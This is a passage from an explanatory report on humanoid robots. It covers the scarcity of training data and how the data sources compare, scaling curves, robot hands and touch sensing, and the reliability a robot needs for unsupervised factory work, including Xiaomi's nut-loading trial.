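But an hour of robot data is more repetitive than an hour of reading. An hour of reading at the speed above covers 15,000 words, with few repeated sentences. An hour of video at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 images, most of them nearly identical to the one before, and a robot on a production line repeats the same movements all day. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, robot recordings are so highly correlated that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data. Because of this repetition, even 100,000 years of robot data might not be enough.

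The gap is also smaller because a vision-language-action model starts with knowledge from the web, so robot data mainly has to teach it movement, and because a factory robot does not need a chatbot's breadth. Nobody knows how much these two differences reduce the 100,000-year estimate. The estimate shows how scarce robot data was in 2025, but it is a poor forecast of when there will be enough.

### What each source offers

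| Source | What it supplies | What it lacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Images with the exact commands for that robot | Variety, natural speed | Operators, robots and resetting scenes |
| Simulation | Unlimited attempts with every force known | Accurate friction, contact and bending | Computing and building scenes |
| People wearing cameras | Many places, objects and skills | Robot commands, touch | Cleaning and labelling the video |
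| Other types of robot | Real commands and real contact | The right body and camera positions | Low, once someone has published the data |
| Working fleets | Real objects and real failures | Variety of tasks | Robots good enough to employ |

Teleoperation gives the most directly usable data, but collecting it is slow. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50 people took 12 months to collect the 350 hours in the DROID dataset. It puts the price of even a low-cost teleoperation station at about $20,000, and the world's public supply of robot data at roughly 20,000 hours. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation took two people and yielded 14 minutes of demonstrations per person-hour, while one person recording their own work on video produced 45 minutes. More robot data does improve performance. In *UniWAM*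 (2026), average task completion under unfamiliar conditions rose from 0.35 with 250 hours of robot recordings to 0.67 with 5,000.

Simulation has worked much better for teaching robots to move than for teaching them to handle objects. Goldberg attributes the difference to contact, since an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A modest amount of human data can be enough for movement. *PASSAGE* (2026) describes a humanoid that learned to cross cluttered spaces by training first on captured human motion and then with reinforcement learning. Its success rate was 84.3 percent with 6 hours of captured motion and 96.4 percent with 100 hours.

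Results for handling objects are more modest. NVIDIA generated artificial robot recordings of 12 kinds of action and added them to the training data of its GR00T N1.5 model, which then achieved what the company calls "non-trivial results" on those actions. The previous version mostly repeated tasks it had already learned.

Much recent work uses video from people wearing cameras. Software estimates the positions of the hands in each frame and converts them into robot movements. Ma and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 hours of such video and another on 5,000 hours of recordings from various robots, then trained both further on 1,500 demonstrations from a single type of robot. On 25 new tasks, prediction error kept falling as they added video but leveled off as they added robot data.

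The abstract of *HumanScale* also reports success rates on physical robots that were 52.5 percent higher under familiar conditions and 90 percent higher under unfamiliar ones, apparently relative to pretraining on robot data. However, the introduction describes those trials as a comparison with a model pretrained on neither human video nor robot data, so the advantage over robot data is unclear. The researchers also selected their video from a million-hour collection for its diversity. The result may therefore reflect the variety of the data more than whether it came from people or robots.

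*Zeva-Ego* (2026) compared human video with robot demonstrations on a simulated benchmark. Training on 10,000 hours of video raised a policy's success rate from 63.8 to 75.3 percent, while 2,000 hours of demonstrations raised it to 74.7 percent, so an hour of demonstrations helped about as much as four to five hours of video. In an hour of work, a person can record only about three times as much video as teleoperated demonstrations, so video recorded specially for training may not be cheaper. The two ratios come from different studies and tasks, so the comparison is rough. Video is much more clearly cheaper when people wear the camera during work they would be doing anyway.

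Results conflict on whether small amounts of human video help. *UniWAM* found that human video helped only from about 1,000 hours upwards. In *HumanEgo* (2026), which used 30 minutes of data in total, replacing a quarter of the teleoperated recordings with human video raised success from 65 to 72.5 percent, and using only human video raised it to 95 percent. The results probably differ because *HumanEgo* used a method designed to hide the differences between human and robot bodies, whereas *UniWAM* used video for broad pretraining.

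*EgoLoAF* (2026) reports that, on a Unitree G1 humanoid, policies trained on human recordings of the task had an average task score of 73.1, compared with 74.4 for policies trained on the same number of teleoperated frames. One of the four tasks combined grasping, walking, squatting and closing a cabinet door. The policies trained on human recordings also received extra information about how hands and objects should meet, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data source.

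A handheld gripper with a camera is a compromise between video and teleoperation. A person uses it like a pair of tongs, and the recordings closely match what a robot with that gripper would see and do. *EgoLive* (2026) points out that this data transfers less well to robots with different hands.

### Which data helped Toyota's policies

In February 2026, Lin and colleagues published the most systematic comparison so far of training data for large behavior models. They started with 523 hours of teleoperated demonstrations from Toyota Research Institute's table-mounted arms and added other kinds of data, a practice called co-training. They trained 89 policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 physical trials.

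| Added data | Effect on new conditions and tasks |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers about images | Helped |
| Written descriptions of the robot's movements | Helped |
| 1,150 hours of recordings from other robots | Helped, mostly in the first phase of training |
| Human video, converted into written descriptions | Helped |
| Human video, converted into movement codes | Helped only when robot data was scarce |
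| The robot's own movements, compressed into tokens | No significant gain, and one form did worse on new tasks |

None of the added kinds of data significantly changed performance on familiar tasks. When Lin and colleagues combined all the useful kinds, the policy succeeded in 72.6 percent of simulated trials on new tasks, a 36.4 percent improvement over robot data alone. In physical tests of following instructions, average task completion was 69.4 percent, a 45.3 percent improvement. They then trained the model further on three long new tasks, such as packing a string bag, with 200 demonstrations each. It completed 90.2 percent of the work on average, 22.8 percent better than a model pretrained only on robot data.

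The "new tasks" in simulation were skills missing from the training data, but they involved familiar objects and surroundings, so they were less novel than tasks in an unfamiliar kitchen. In one test, the robot had to put a familiar object where the demonstrations had put a different one.

The most useful additions all involved language, probably because training on robot data alone damages what the underlying model has already learned. After training only on robot recordings, the vision-language model could no longer produce text. Mixing in images and text preserved that ability, and policies that kept it also performed better in unfamiliar situations.

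In this study, human video helped when GPT-5 described it in words, but when software reduced it to movement codes, it helped only if there was little robot data. That seems to contradict the good results from learning hand movements directly, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their codes were coarse and suggest that detailed finger movements might be more useful. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EgoScale*. Pretraining on wrist movements alone worked poorly on all their tasks, and adding the angles of every finger joint gave the most consistent results.

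### What the scaling curves measure

A scaling curve shows how a result changes as developers add data. Generalist AI fitted the formula

*L*(*D*) = (*D*c/*D*)^α

where *D* is the amount of pretraining data, *L* is the policy's error in predicting recorded actions after further training on a task, and *D*c and α are constants. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would reduce the error by about 21 percent, and halving it would take 1,024 times as much. Developers can therefore predict progress on such a curve, but each further step gets more expensive.

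The formula describes prediction error, but what matters in a factory is whether the robot completes its tasks. Generalist AI reports that success on physical robots also rose with more pretraining, though it did not fit a formula to those results. Evaluators in those trials did not know which model was running. Several newer studies measure task performance more directly, including *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) and *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026).

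| Study | Data varied | Result | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist AI | Up to 270,000 hours from wearables | Power law | Prediction error |
| Ma and colleagues | 100 to 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0234 to 0.0204 | Prediction error on new tasks |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video | 0.30 to 0.71 | Physical task completion, with partial credit |
| *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* | 0 to 7,831 hours of human video | Rises at every step | Physical success on four tasks |
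| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* | 3,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data | Rises steadily | Success on 25 tasks with three types of robot |

Zheng and colleagues' curve is one of the more informative, because they published both kinds of measurement. Their five tasks were difficult, including separating one card from a deck and drawing liquid into a syringe, and the robot had hands with 22 degrees of freedom. They give the prediction error as

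*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln *D*

and define *D* as the number of hours. Taken literally, this makes the error negative beyond about 3,000 hours, which is impossible, so *D* presumably counts thousands of hours. Even then the line would reach zero at about 3 million hours, and the curve has to flatten before that. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) also asks how much of the gain depends on the robot's unusually human-like hands.

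Prediction error can also be badly misleading. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of picking up a ball with a cheap robot arm and compared their prediction errors with the results of 930 physical trials. Among the policies trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower errors tended to do worse on the robot. The one with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials, and in 96 percent of its trials the arm never moved. Tests on recorded demonstrations cannot reveal this failure because the demonstrator always moved.

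Within each kind of policy, error and success improved together, as Zheng and colleagues found. But both followed the amount of data, and among policies trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not predict which would succeed. Cowling studied only one task and used far less data than the companies do, so the exact numbers may not apply more widely. Cutting the motionless start from the recordings raised success from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70 in matched comparisons, with no new data.

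The amount of data a task needs also depends on how precise it must be. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) finds that the logarithm of the number of demonstrations grows in proportion to 1/(*P* − *c*), where *P* is the tolerance and *c* is a limit that depends on the task. If a tolerance 2 millimetres above the limit takes 10 times as many demonstrations as a very loose one, a tolerance 1 millimetre above it would take 100 times as many, and one half a millimetre above it would take 10,000 times as many. For Atlas, fitting parts together would therefore take far more demonstrations than setting them out in order.

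Pretraining can greatly reduce the robot data that each new task requires. In April 2026 Generalist AI announced GEN-1, which it pretrained on half a million hours of human data from wearables. With about one hour of robot data per task, GEN-1 averaged 99 percent success at servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. Its predecessor averaged 64 percent, and a model without pretraining averaged 19 percent. This is strong evidence that pretraining on large-scale human data helps real robots. The company also changed its algorithms, however, so the gain over the predecessor does not come from data alone. Generalist AI says that not every task it tried reached 99 percent.

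By August, a newer model could attempt some tasks after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, according to Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*. The model succeeded 59 percent of the time across 10 short, simple tasks, and 83 percent after training on five minutes of data per task. The demonstration could come from a simulator, although the model had never trained on simulated data.

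### Can robots collect the data at work?

Goldberg expects data-driven methods to produce general-purpose robots eventually, but thinks waiting for enough data would take too long. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful sooner, so they can collect data while they earn money. Engineers would split a job into modules, such as locating an object, planning a path and controlling the motors, and test or replace each separately. They would use learned components where those work better. The Atlas policy that sends targets to a model predictive controller already combines learning with conventional engineering.

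Goldberg's main examples are Waymo's robot taxis and Ambi's parcel sorters. Over four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of data, which the company also used to develop package stacking, a rather different skill. People still help a few times an hour, when a machine drops a package. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this argument, but the data is real, and no teleoperation programme he knew of in 2025 had collected nearly as much. Closing the gap would still take a much larger fleet, because at 5.5 years of data per year, Ambi alone would need about 18,000 years.

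Other roboticists have more confidence in collecting data directly. Researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich summarise the dispute in a companion article in *Science Robotics*, according to The Robot Report. Generalist AI's results have since strengthened the case for collecting data first, because they suggest that people using wearable devices can supply much of it before any robot is good enough to put to work.

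A fleet's data may also be too narrow. Goldberg concedes that most industrial robots do such repetitive work that companies have had little reason to save the recordings. If 1,000 Atlas robots spent a year putting the same parts into the same racks, they would record 5.8 million hours, more than ten times GEN-1's dataset, but those hours would contain few new objects and almost no new skills. *Teach and Grow* (2026) reports that in large imitation-learning experiments, varied surroundings and objects often helped more than further repetitions. Generalist AI also found that the quality and diversity of data mattered more than its volume.

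Engineers can still use recordings of repetitive work to make a robot more reliable at that job. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 picks will hardly ever appear in a teleoperated dataset, but a fleet will encounter it every day. Whether the recordings help robots learn other jobs is much less certain. *Teach and Grow* points out that existing scaling laws mostly describe training before deployment or extra computation during a single run, not a robot that keeps learning new tasks from its own work. Hyundai could test this by training Atlas for a second factory job with and without the recordings from the first, and comparing how many demonstrations each version needs.

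## Hands and the sense of touch

Even the largest collection of robot recordings contains only what the robots' sensors measured, which for hands has mostly been camera images and joint positions. These work well until a finger touches something. Then force matters at least as much as position, and the hand often blocks the camera's view of the contact.

### What a hand has to do at contact

A hand has to detect contact, control how hard it pushes, sense when an object starts to slip, and sometimes shift the object within its grip. Plugging in an electrical connector, a common job in car assembly, can involve all of these.

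Suppose Atlas holds a plug 30 millimetres long, and the socket leaves half a millimetre of clearance. If the plug has turned by just 2 degrees between the fingers, its tip is about 1 millimetre off and hits the rim. A simple position controller then acts like a spring:

*F* = *k*(*x*_target − *x*)

Here *x* is the position of the hand and *k* is the stiffness. If *k* is 20 newtons per millimetre and the plug is stuck 5 millimetres short of its target, the hand pushes with 100 newtons, which could bend the pins. With a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre, it would push with a harmless 10 newtons, but it would also fail to seat a well-aligned plug that needs 40 newtons. The hand's position is also a poor check on whether the plug is seated, because the latch may click in the last half millimetre, which is within the error of many arms.

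A person does the job largely by feel, and a robot with force sensing can follow a similar procedure.

1. **Touch.** Move forward slowly and stop when the force reaches a few newtons.
2. **Search.** Keep pressing lightly and slide the plug around until the resistance drops, which suggests that the tip has found the opening.
3. **Align.** Turn and shift the plug to reduce the sideways forces.
4. **Seat.** Push harder until the force peaks and suddenly falls as the latch clicks.
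5. **Check.** Pull back gently. A latched plug stays put.

The robot must also react quickly. The 2025 Atlas policy predicted new actions every 0.8 seconds, and a hand moving at 2 centimetres per second covers 16 millimetres in that time, more than half the length of the plug. A faster controller must therefore control the force between predictions.

### How hard to squeeze

When two fingers hold a part from opposite sides, friction has to support its weight. Each finger can supply a friction force of at most *μN*, where *N* is its squeezing force and *μ* is the coefficient of friction. The part stays in the grip only if

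2*μN* ≥ *mg*

so each finger must squeeze with at least *mg*/(2*μ*). The coefficients below are illustrative, since they depend on the fingertip material as well as the part.

| 1 kg part | *μ* | Smallest squeeze per finger |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5 | 9.8 N |
| Oily | 0.1 | 49 N |

A film of oil on a part makes the grip force needed to hold it five times as large, and a camera may not show the oil. Accelerating the part upwards at 5 metres per second squared also increases the required force by about half.

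Some parts would dent if a robot squeezed as hard as it could. If a 1-kilogram part dents at 30 newtons, two fingers can't hold it without denting it once *μ* falls below about 0.16, and the hand has to support it from underneath. In Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human*, Karl Price, a mechanical engineer who works on Atlas's hands, says the aim is to use the least force that still gives a stable grasp. The robot can only get close to that minimum if it detects slip early. If the fingers hold the oily part with 20 newtons each, friction supports only 4 of its 9.8 newtons, and the part falls about 7 millimetres in the first 0.05 seconds. A controller that tightens the grip within that time will probably save the part, but after 0.8 seconds it would be on the floor.

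Turning an object within the hand is harder because some contacts have to roll or slide while others hold. A gripper with two fingers usually has to put a screwdriver down and pick it up again to turn it. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* argues that grippers that only open and close are still enough for a very wide range of tasks, as many demonstrations show, but adds that nobody sees demonstrations of the tasks where they fail. Its examples of difficult cases include door handles and long, thin objects.

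### From a three-fingered gripper to a four-fingered hand

The research Atlas of 2025 had grippers with three fingers, counting the thumb, and seven degrees of freedom. According to heise online's *Three-finger gripper*, the swivelling thumb let them do much of what a five-fingered hand can do. The fingers could bend 90 degrees forwards or backwards. The fingertips had touch sensors and the palm had cameras, and according to Boston Dynamics the robot could recognise when it had dropped something or lost its grip.

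Boston Dynamics presented a new hand on 1 October 2026. The table is based on the company's account of the gripper and on Europa Press' *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (2026), which quotes the company's announcement of the hand.

| | Gripper of 2025 | Hand of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fingers, including thumb | 3 | 4 |
| Degrees of freedom | 7 | 13 (thumb 4, other fingers 3 each) |
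| Touch sensors | Fingertips | Fingertips and palm |
| Load | Over 45 kg | Over 45 kg |
| Main purpose | Gripping objects | Manipulating them and using tools |

The extra joints matter because a fingertip generally needs three joints to move in all three directions, and the old fingers averaged little more than two. The new thumb can slide its tip along and across the other fingers and pinch precisely against any of them.

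The 45-kilogram load figure is less informative about dexterity, because a robot would normally carry that much weight on bent fingers or against its body. To hold it between two fingertips by friction alone, each finger would have to press with about 440 newtons, even if the part were dry.

*드릴로 구멍 뚫고 너트 조이고* (김, 2026) describes a company video in which Atlas picks up a drill bit, fits it into an electric drill, and presses the button to drill a hole in wood. Atlas also threads a small nut onto a bolt with its fingertips, turns a drumstick in its hand, and moves two golf balls at once. The old gripper was not built for these kinds of movement. The company says the new hand suits tools including screwdrivers, grinders, nail guns and welding torches.

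Neither Europa Press nor 김 reports whether a policy or a teleoperator controlled the robot in these scenes. N+1's *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца* (2026) does not settle this either, but it describes the first experiments in transferring policies from simulation to the physical hand, which suggests that learned control of the hand was at an early stage. Until Boston Dynamics clarifies this, the video is good evidence of the hand's mechanical abilities but only weak evidence of what Atlas can do with it autonomously.

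The engineers left out the little finger deliberately. They used simulations and 3D-printed models, and also fastened their own little fingers to their ring fingers for a day to find out what they could no longer do. They concluded that a fifth finger was not worth three more actuators, partly because each added actuator makes a failure more likely. If each actuator had a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one failure would be 13 percent for a hand with 7 actuators, 23 percent with 13, and 28 percent with 16.

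The engineers with taped fingers still had the skin and reflexes of a human hand, so their experiment tested how many fingers a tool user needs, not whether the robot's fingers can feel enough.

### What touch sensors measure

Robot hands use several kinds of touch sensor, and each has a characteristic weakness.

| Sensor | What it measures | How it wears or fails |
|---|---|---|
| Resistive | Pressure, from the changing resistance of a soft layer | The layer creeps and wears, so readings drift |
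| Capacitive | Pressure, from the gap between two conductors | The soft layer fatigues, and moisture can disturb it |
| Piezoelectric | Vibration and sudden changes in force, but not a steady push | Brittle materials can crack |
| Magnetic | Pressure and sideways force, from the movement of magnets in a soft skin | The skin wears but is often replaceable, and steel parts can disturb readings |
| Camera behind a soft gel | The shape of the contact and how the gel stretches | The gel scratches and tears |
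| Strain gauges | Total force and torque on a fingertip or wrist | Little surface wear, but a hard knock can damage them |

To detect slip, a robot should ideally measure sideways force as well as pressure, because an object starts to slide when the sideways force at a contact exceeds the pressing force times the coefficient of friction. Reports describe the Atlas sensors as dense arrays of pressure sensors. If they measure only pressure, software has to infer slip from changes in the pressure pattern or from forces at the joints. Honda's robot hand has a six-axis force sensor (three forces and three torques) in each fingertip and 288 channels of touch sensing across the fingers and palm.

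Joints can also serve as touch sensors. When something presses on a finger, the force travels back through the gears to the motor. *NEO's Hands*, by 1X, the maker of the NEO household humanoid, explains why most robots don't detect it. A force of 1 newton applied 5 centimetres from a joint produces a torque of 50 millinewton-metres. With a gear ratio of 10:1, about 5 millinewton-metres reach the motor. With a ratio of 200:1, only 0.25 do, which friction in the gears can easily hide. 1X uses ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1. Boston Dynamics also wants Atlas's finger joints to move easily when pushed, so that proprioception can detect contact and the skin sensors only have to add detail.

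### Why strong, small and durable hands are hard to build

The gears that make contact forces hard to sense also increase the torque of small motors. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its volume, so halving its length and diameter cuts the torque to about an eighth. Engineers can compensate with a higher gear ratio, which reduces sensitivity, or put larger motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with tendons, which can stretch and wear. Boston Dynamics puts identical, replaceable actuators in the joints. This makes repair and simulation easier but limits how slim the fingers can be, and the new hand is about the size of a large human hand.

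*How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes Alberto Rodriguez, Boston Dynamics' director of robot behaviour, as telling IEEE Spectrum that "hands are a ruthless design trade-off." Rodriguez thinks many current designs sacrifice reliability and ease of manufacture. The magazine is more critical and considers hands that fit everything into a human shape good only for research and demonstrations for now.

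In an interview with Humanoid.guide, the hand designer Rob Knight says many humanoid teams build everything else and then stall at the hands. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has repeatedly called the hand and forearm the hardest part of the company's Optimus humanoid to engineer. Popular Science reports that an early gripper for Boston Dynamics' electric Atlas tended to fail with extended use and that engineers made its successor more rugged.

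Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who helped create the Roomba and whose current company builds wheeled warehouse robots, thinks no jointed robot finger has yet combined the toughness, force and working life that industry needs. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he points out that factories still mostly use suction cups and grippers with two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s.

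Manufacturers' newer durability figures are better but hard to compare. Honda's hand completed 450,000 test cycles under various loads, equivalent to about 15 months of work for a robot that picks up 60 parts an hour for 16 hours a day. But only 24,000 of those cycles, or 25 days of such work, involved lifting a 5-kilogram weight. Koetsier reports in *Neo’s amazing new hands* that 1X has tested the wrist joints of its hand for more than two million cycles under load. At one cycle per pick, that would be more than five years of work, but a single pick may move a joint several times, and the figure covers only the wrists, not the more delicate fingers.

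Robot hands have to withstand knocks as well as wear. Honda's hand can detect a collision at 1.23 metres per second, the speed an object reaches after falling about 8 centimetres, and switch to a control mode that absorbs the impact. When a humanoid falls, its hand may hit the floor three or four times as fast, and Price wants Atlas's hand to survive even the robot landing on it.

### Brooks's argument that video cannot teach dexterity

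Brooks also doubts that better hands would be enough, because of how companies train them. The argument runs as follows.

1. **Learning succeeded elsewhere because engineers gave it the right input.** Speech recognition starts from sound that software has already split into frequency bands, image recognition from pixels arranged in a grid, and language models from text divided into tokens. People had spent decades or centuries learning to record speech, pictures and words so that other people could understand them later.
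2. **Human dexterity depends on rich touch.** The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Biologists have found 15 families of nerve cells involved in touch.
3. **Training data leaves touch out.** Brooks names Figure and Tesla as companies that were betting on video of people at work. Teleoperation adds little, since operators feel hardly any of what the robot touches. Nor does anyone have an established way to record touch, store it and play it back.
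4. **Training on video will therefore not produce dexterity,** however much video companies collect.

Brooks also questions what robots learn, because a policy only reacts to what the robot senses, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. His business interest in wheeled robots may colour the essay, but its reasoning doesn't depend on that interest.

Brooks supports his argument for the importance of touch with two videos from the laboratory of the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised. She fumbles for the matches, cannot pick up one that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long. She could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, so the difference came only from her numb fingertips.

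The woman in the experiment still managed to light the match without touch at her fingertips. She could use her eyes, try again and line up the matches first. This suggests that a robot with poor touch might do many delicate jobs slowly and after several attempts, which would be tolerable in some homes but useless on most production lines.

### Tasks without touch, and what touch adds

Robots have already done a lot without a sense of touch. The Atlas policy that handled rope, cloth and a car tyre had no touch input. Zheng and colleagues' policy, pretrained on human video that contained no touch data, did fairly well on delicate tasks with cards and syringes. These results count against a strong reading of Brooks, which implies that robots can't do such tasks without touch data.

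Success with cloth and rope is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that robots need touch for some tasks. Cloth and rope can move a centimetre without spoiling the job, and most of that movement is visible. Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who estimated from videos that policies trained on demonstrations were precise to 1 to 3 centimetres. The plug in the earlier example must be positioned to within half a millimetre, and the fingers hide the contact. Boston Dynamics seems to agree at least in part. In 2025 it listed control of grip force through touch among its next research topics, and Rodriguez and colleagues argue that people adapt to a heavy object's shape, mass and stiffness by feel.

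*ForceVLA* (Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of adding force and torque readings to the camera images used by a vision-language-action model. Across five contact-heavy tasks, the model succeeded about 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 37 percent for a π0 model without force input. Its success rate reached 80 percent on tasks such as inserting a plug. These results support Brooks's premise that touch matters. But a robot may not need nearly 17,000 receptors to benefit, because the sensing in this study was far cruder than human skin and measured forces on the whole gripper rather than the pattern at each fingertip. Even at 80 percent success, one plug insertion in five would fail, which would stop a production line many times a day.

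The weakest step in the argument is the inference that robots trained on video won't be dexterous because video leaves out touch. Few developers now train on video alone. Video can supply the order of the steps in a task and the rough path of the hands, and practice on a robot can supply the rest. Brooks describes one way to collect the missing data, from Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from their own. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's, sensors record what the robot's fingers touch, and the wearer feels the forces at the joints. Brooks calls this a step beyond visual data, but far from human touch.

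A policy can also learn from touch in simulation, and Boston Dynamics designed the new Atlas hand with simulation in mind. The simulator computes the force at every contact, so nobody has to record touch data. According to 김, the engineers use domain randomisation for the hand too, varying the shapes of objects as well as the physics. As with other handling tasks, the difficulty is simulating contact accurately enough. Figure says the fingertip sensors in its Figure 03 humanoid can detect a weight of three grams, Popular Science reports.

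Brooks's concern about recording touch remains even when hands have more sensors. Developers can pool pictures from different cameras because they look much alike, but 288 channels from Honda's hand have no obvious counterpart on Atlas. Readings from the same hand can also change as its skin wears. If a company upgrades its sensors, much of its old touch data may no longer fit, and the web has no comparable data to use instead.

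## How rare failures must be for unsupervised work

Even a robot with capable hands and a well-trained policy will sometimes fail. Whether it can work unsupervised depends on how often it fails. The acceptable failure rate is lower than most people would guess, because the robot must do many jobs in a shift, each with many steps.

### From one step to a whole shift

If a job has *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A ten-step job with 99 percent success at each step therefore succeeds about 90 percent of the time. The table extends this to an eight-hour shift on a production line with a takt time (the time allowed for each unit) of 76 seconds, or about 379 jobs per shift.

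| Success rate of each step | Success rate of a ten-step job | Failed jobs per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 3.8 |
| 99.97% | 99.7% | 1.1 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.4 |

A robot that fails 36 times a shift can look the same on video as one that fails once every few days. Ten minutes of uncut footage covers about eight jobs, and the less reliable robot still has a 45 percent chance of completing eight in a row. A company that films it three times has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one flawless recording.

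A robot that averages one failure per shift fails 1 time in 379, a success rate of about 99.7 percent. Even then, roughly a quarter of shifts would have two or more failures. For 95 percent of shifts to have at most one failure, the robot would have to succeed about 99.9 percent of the time.

A robot that fails with probability *f* completes *n* jobs in a row with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If *f* is 1/379, the chance of completing 1,134 jobs in a row is just under 5 percent, so a tester who sees that many without a failure can be 95 percent confident that *f* is below 1/379. The test takes about 24 hours of work. If the robot fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 1,800 jobs. A test with 50 successes in 50 trials, which is fairly large by the standards of robotics research, shows with the same confidence only that the failure rate is below about 6 percent.

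### Xiaomi's nut-loading trial

In March 2026, Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, published unusually specific figures for a humanoid on a production line. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Factory for Auto Assembly* says the robot worked in the workshop that casts large parts of the car body. It took self-tapping nuts, which cut their own thread, from an automatic feeder and placed them on fixtures. Other machinery then tightened them into the floor of the car.

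Xiaomi's robot only had to put nuts on pins, but the nuts often went on crooked. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), the grooves inside the nut, small differences in the robot's grip and the magnetic pull of the positioning pin could each spoil the alignment. Xiaomi used a vision-language-action model with 4.7 billion parameters, trained partly by reinforcement learning. A separate model used touch to adjust the grip, according to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026).

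The robot worked autonomously for three hours and kept up with the line's fastest takt time, 76 seconds. It loaded both sides of the station correctly in 90.2 percent of cycles. Xiaomi's *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, a stock-exchange filing, reports the same percentage.

Three hours at 76 seconds per cycle is at most 142 cycles, so the robot failed about 14 times. With so few cycles, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 94 percent. At the reported rate, an eight-hour shift of 379 cycles would include about 37 failures, or one every 13 minutes. Xiaomi counted a cycle as successful only if both sides were right. If the sides failed independently, the robot got each side right about 95 percent of the time.

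According to the filing, the success rate at the nut station had risen to 98 percent by July, which would mean seven or eight failures per shift. Robots had also started on two other jobs, sorting side covers for the centre console and folding returnable boxes, and succeeded 90 percent of the time at each. Parolari (2026) stresses in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* that the 98 percent applied to one task and that people still had to intervene.

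Human workers at the nut station do only about one percentage point better than the robot, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). That implies nearly four bad results per shift, presumably without constant supervision. A 99 percent success rate is evidently good enough for a person, who can usually tell when a nut is crooked and knows what to do about it. Whether it is good enough for a robot depends on the robot's ability to notice and deal with crooked nuts too.

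Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, set a much higher bar when he said that a real factory needs a 100 percent success rate across 10,000 tasks (translated in *Xiaomi Humanoid Robots Begin Internships in Car Factories*, Zhang and Xing, 2026). A robot would have to succeed 99.993 percent of the time to have even a 50 percent chance of completing 10,000 tasks in a row. Xiaomi's own workers would almost never complete that many without a failure, so the remark is probably best read as a contrast with the laboratory rather than as a specification.

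### How many robots one person can tend

At Xiaomi's March rate, a robot would need 37 interventions in an eight-hour shift. If each took a person two minutes, they would total 74 minutes, so one person could tend about six such robots. The number of robots per person would rise quickly as failures became rarer.

| Success rate | Interventions per robot per shift | Average time between them | Attendant's time per robot | Most robots one person can tend |
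|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90.2% | 37 | 13 minutes | 74 minutes | 6 |
| 98% | 7.6 | 63 minutes | 15 minutes | 31 |
| 99% | 3.8 | 2 hours | 8 minutes | 63 |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 21 hours | Under 1 minute | 633 |

These ratios are upper limits because failures can overlap. With six robots at 90.2 percent, a second robot will often fail while the attendant is still busy with the first. In a standard queueing calculation that assumes random failures and repair times that vary around two minutes, each robot would stand still for about a quarter of the shift. With three robots per person, that falls to about a sixth. The attendant also has to walk between robots, and at 99.9 percent, some of the 633 stations in a large plant would be too far away to reach within two minutes.

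The number of robots at a station matters too. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) reports that the March trial used two humanoids. If it takes both to do one worker's job, six stations would require 12 robots.

Holm (2026), in *The Humanoid Robot Industry Shipped 16,000 Units in 2025*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from the same trial. Holm also assumes two minutes per failure but argues that each robot would need its own overseer. Charging half of an American worker's time to the robot adds $80,000 a year to its cost. At two minutes per failure, however, corrections over 260 shifts would take only about 320 hours, or 15 percent of a working year, which costs about $25,000 at the wage Holm uses.

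Holm's conclusion does hold for a robot that cannot detect its own failures. Someone then has to watch every cycle, and it makes little difference whether a failure needs correcting every 13 minutes or every two hours. If the robot can detect its failures and raise an alarm, the same person can look after other robots in the meantime. The staffing ratio therefore depends as much on failure detection as on the success rate.

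### What a failure costs

A two-minute repair takes longer than a 76-second cycle, so if the line has to wait, each failure reduces output by more than one car. At a 90.2 percent success rate, the station would complete about 328 cycles in a shift instead of 379.

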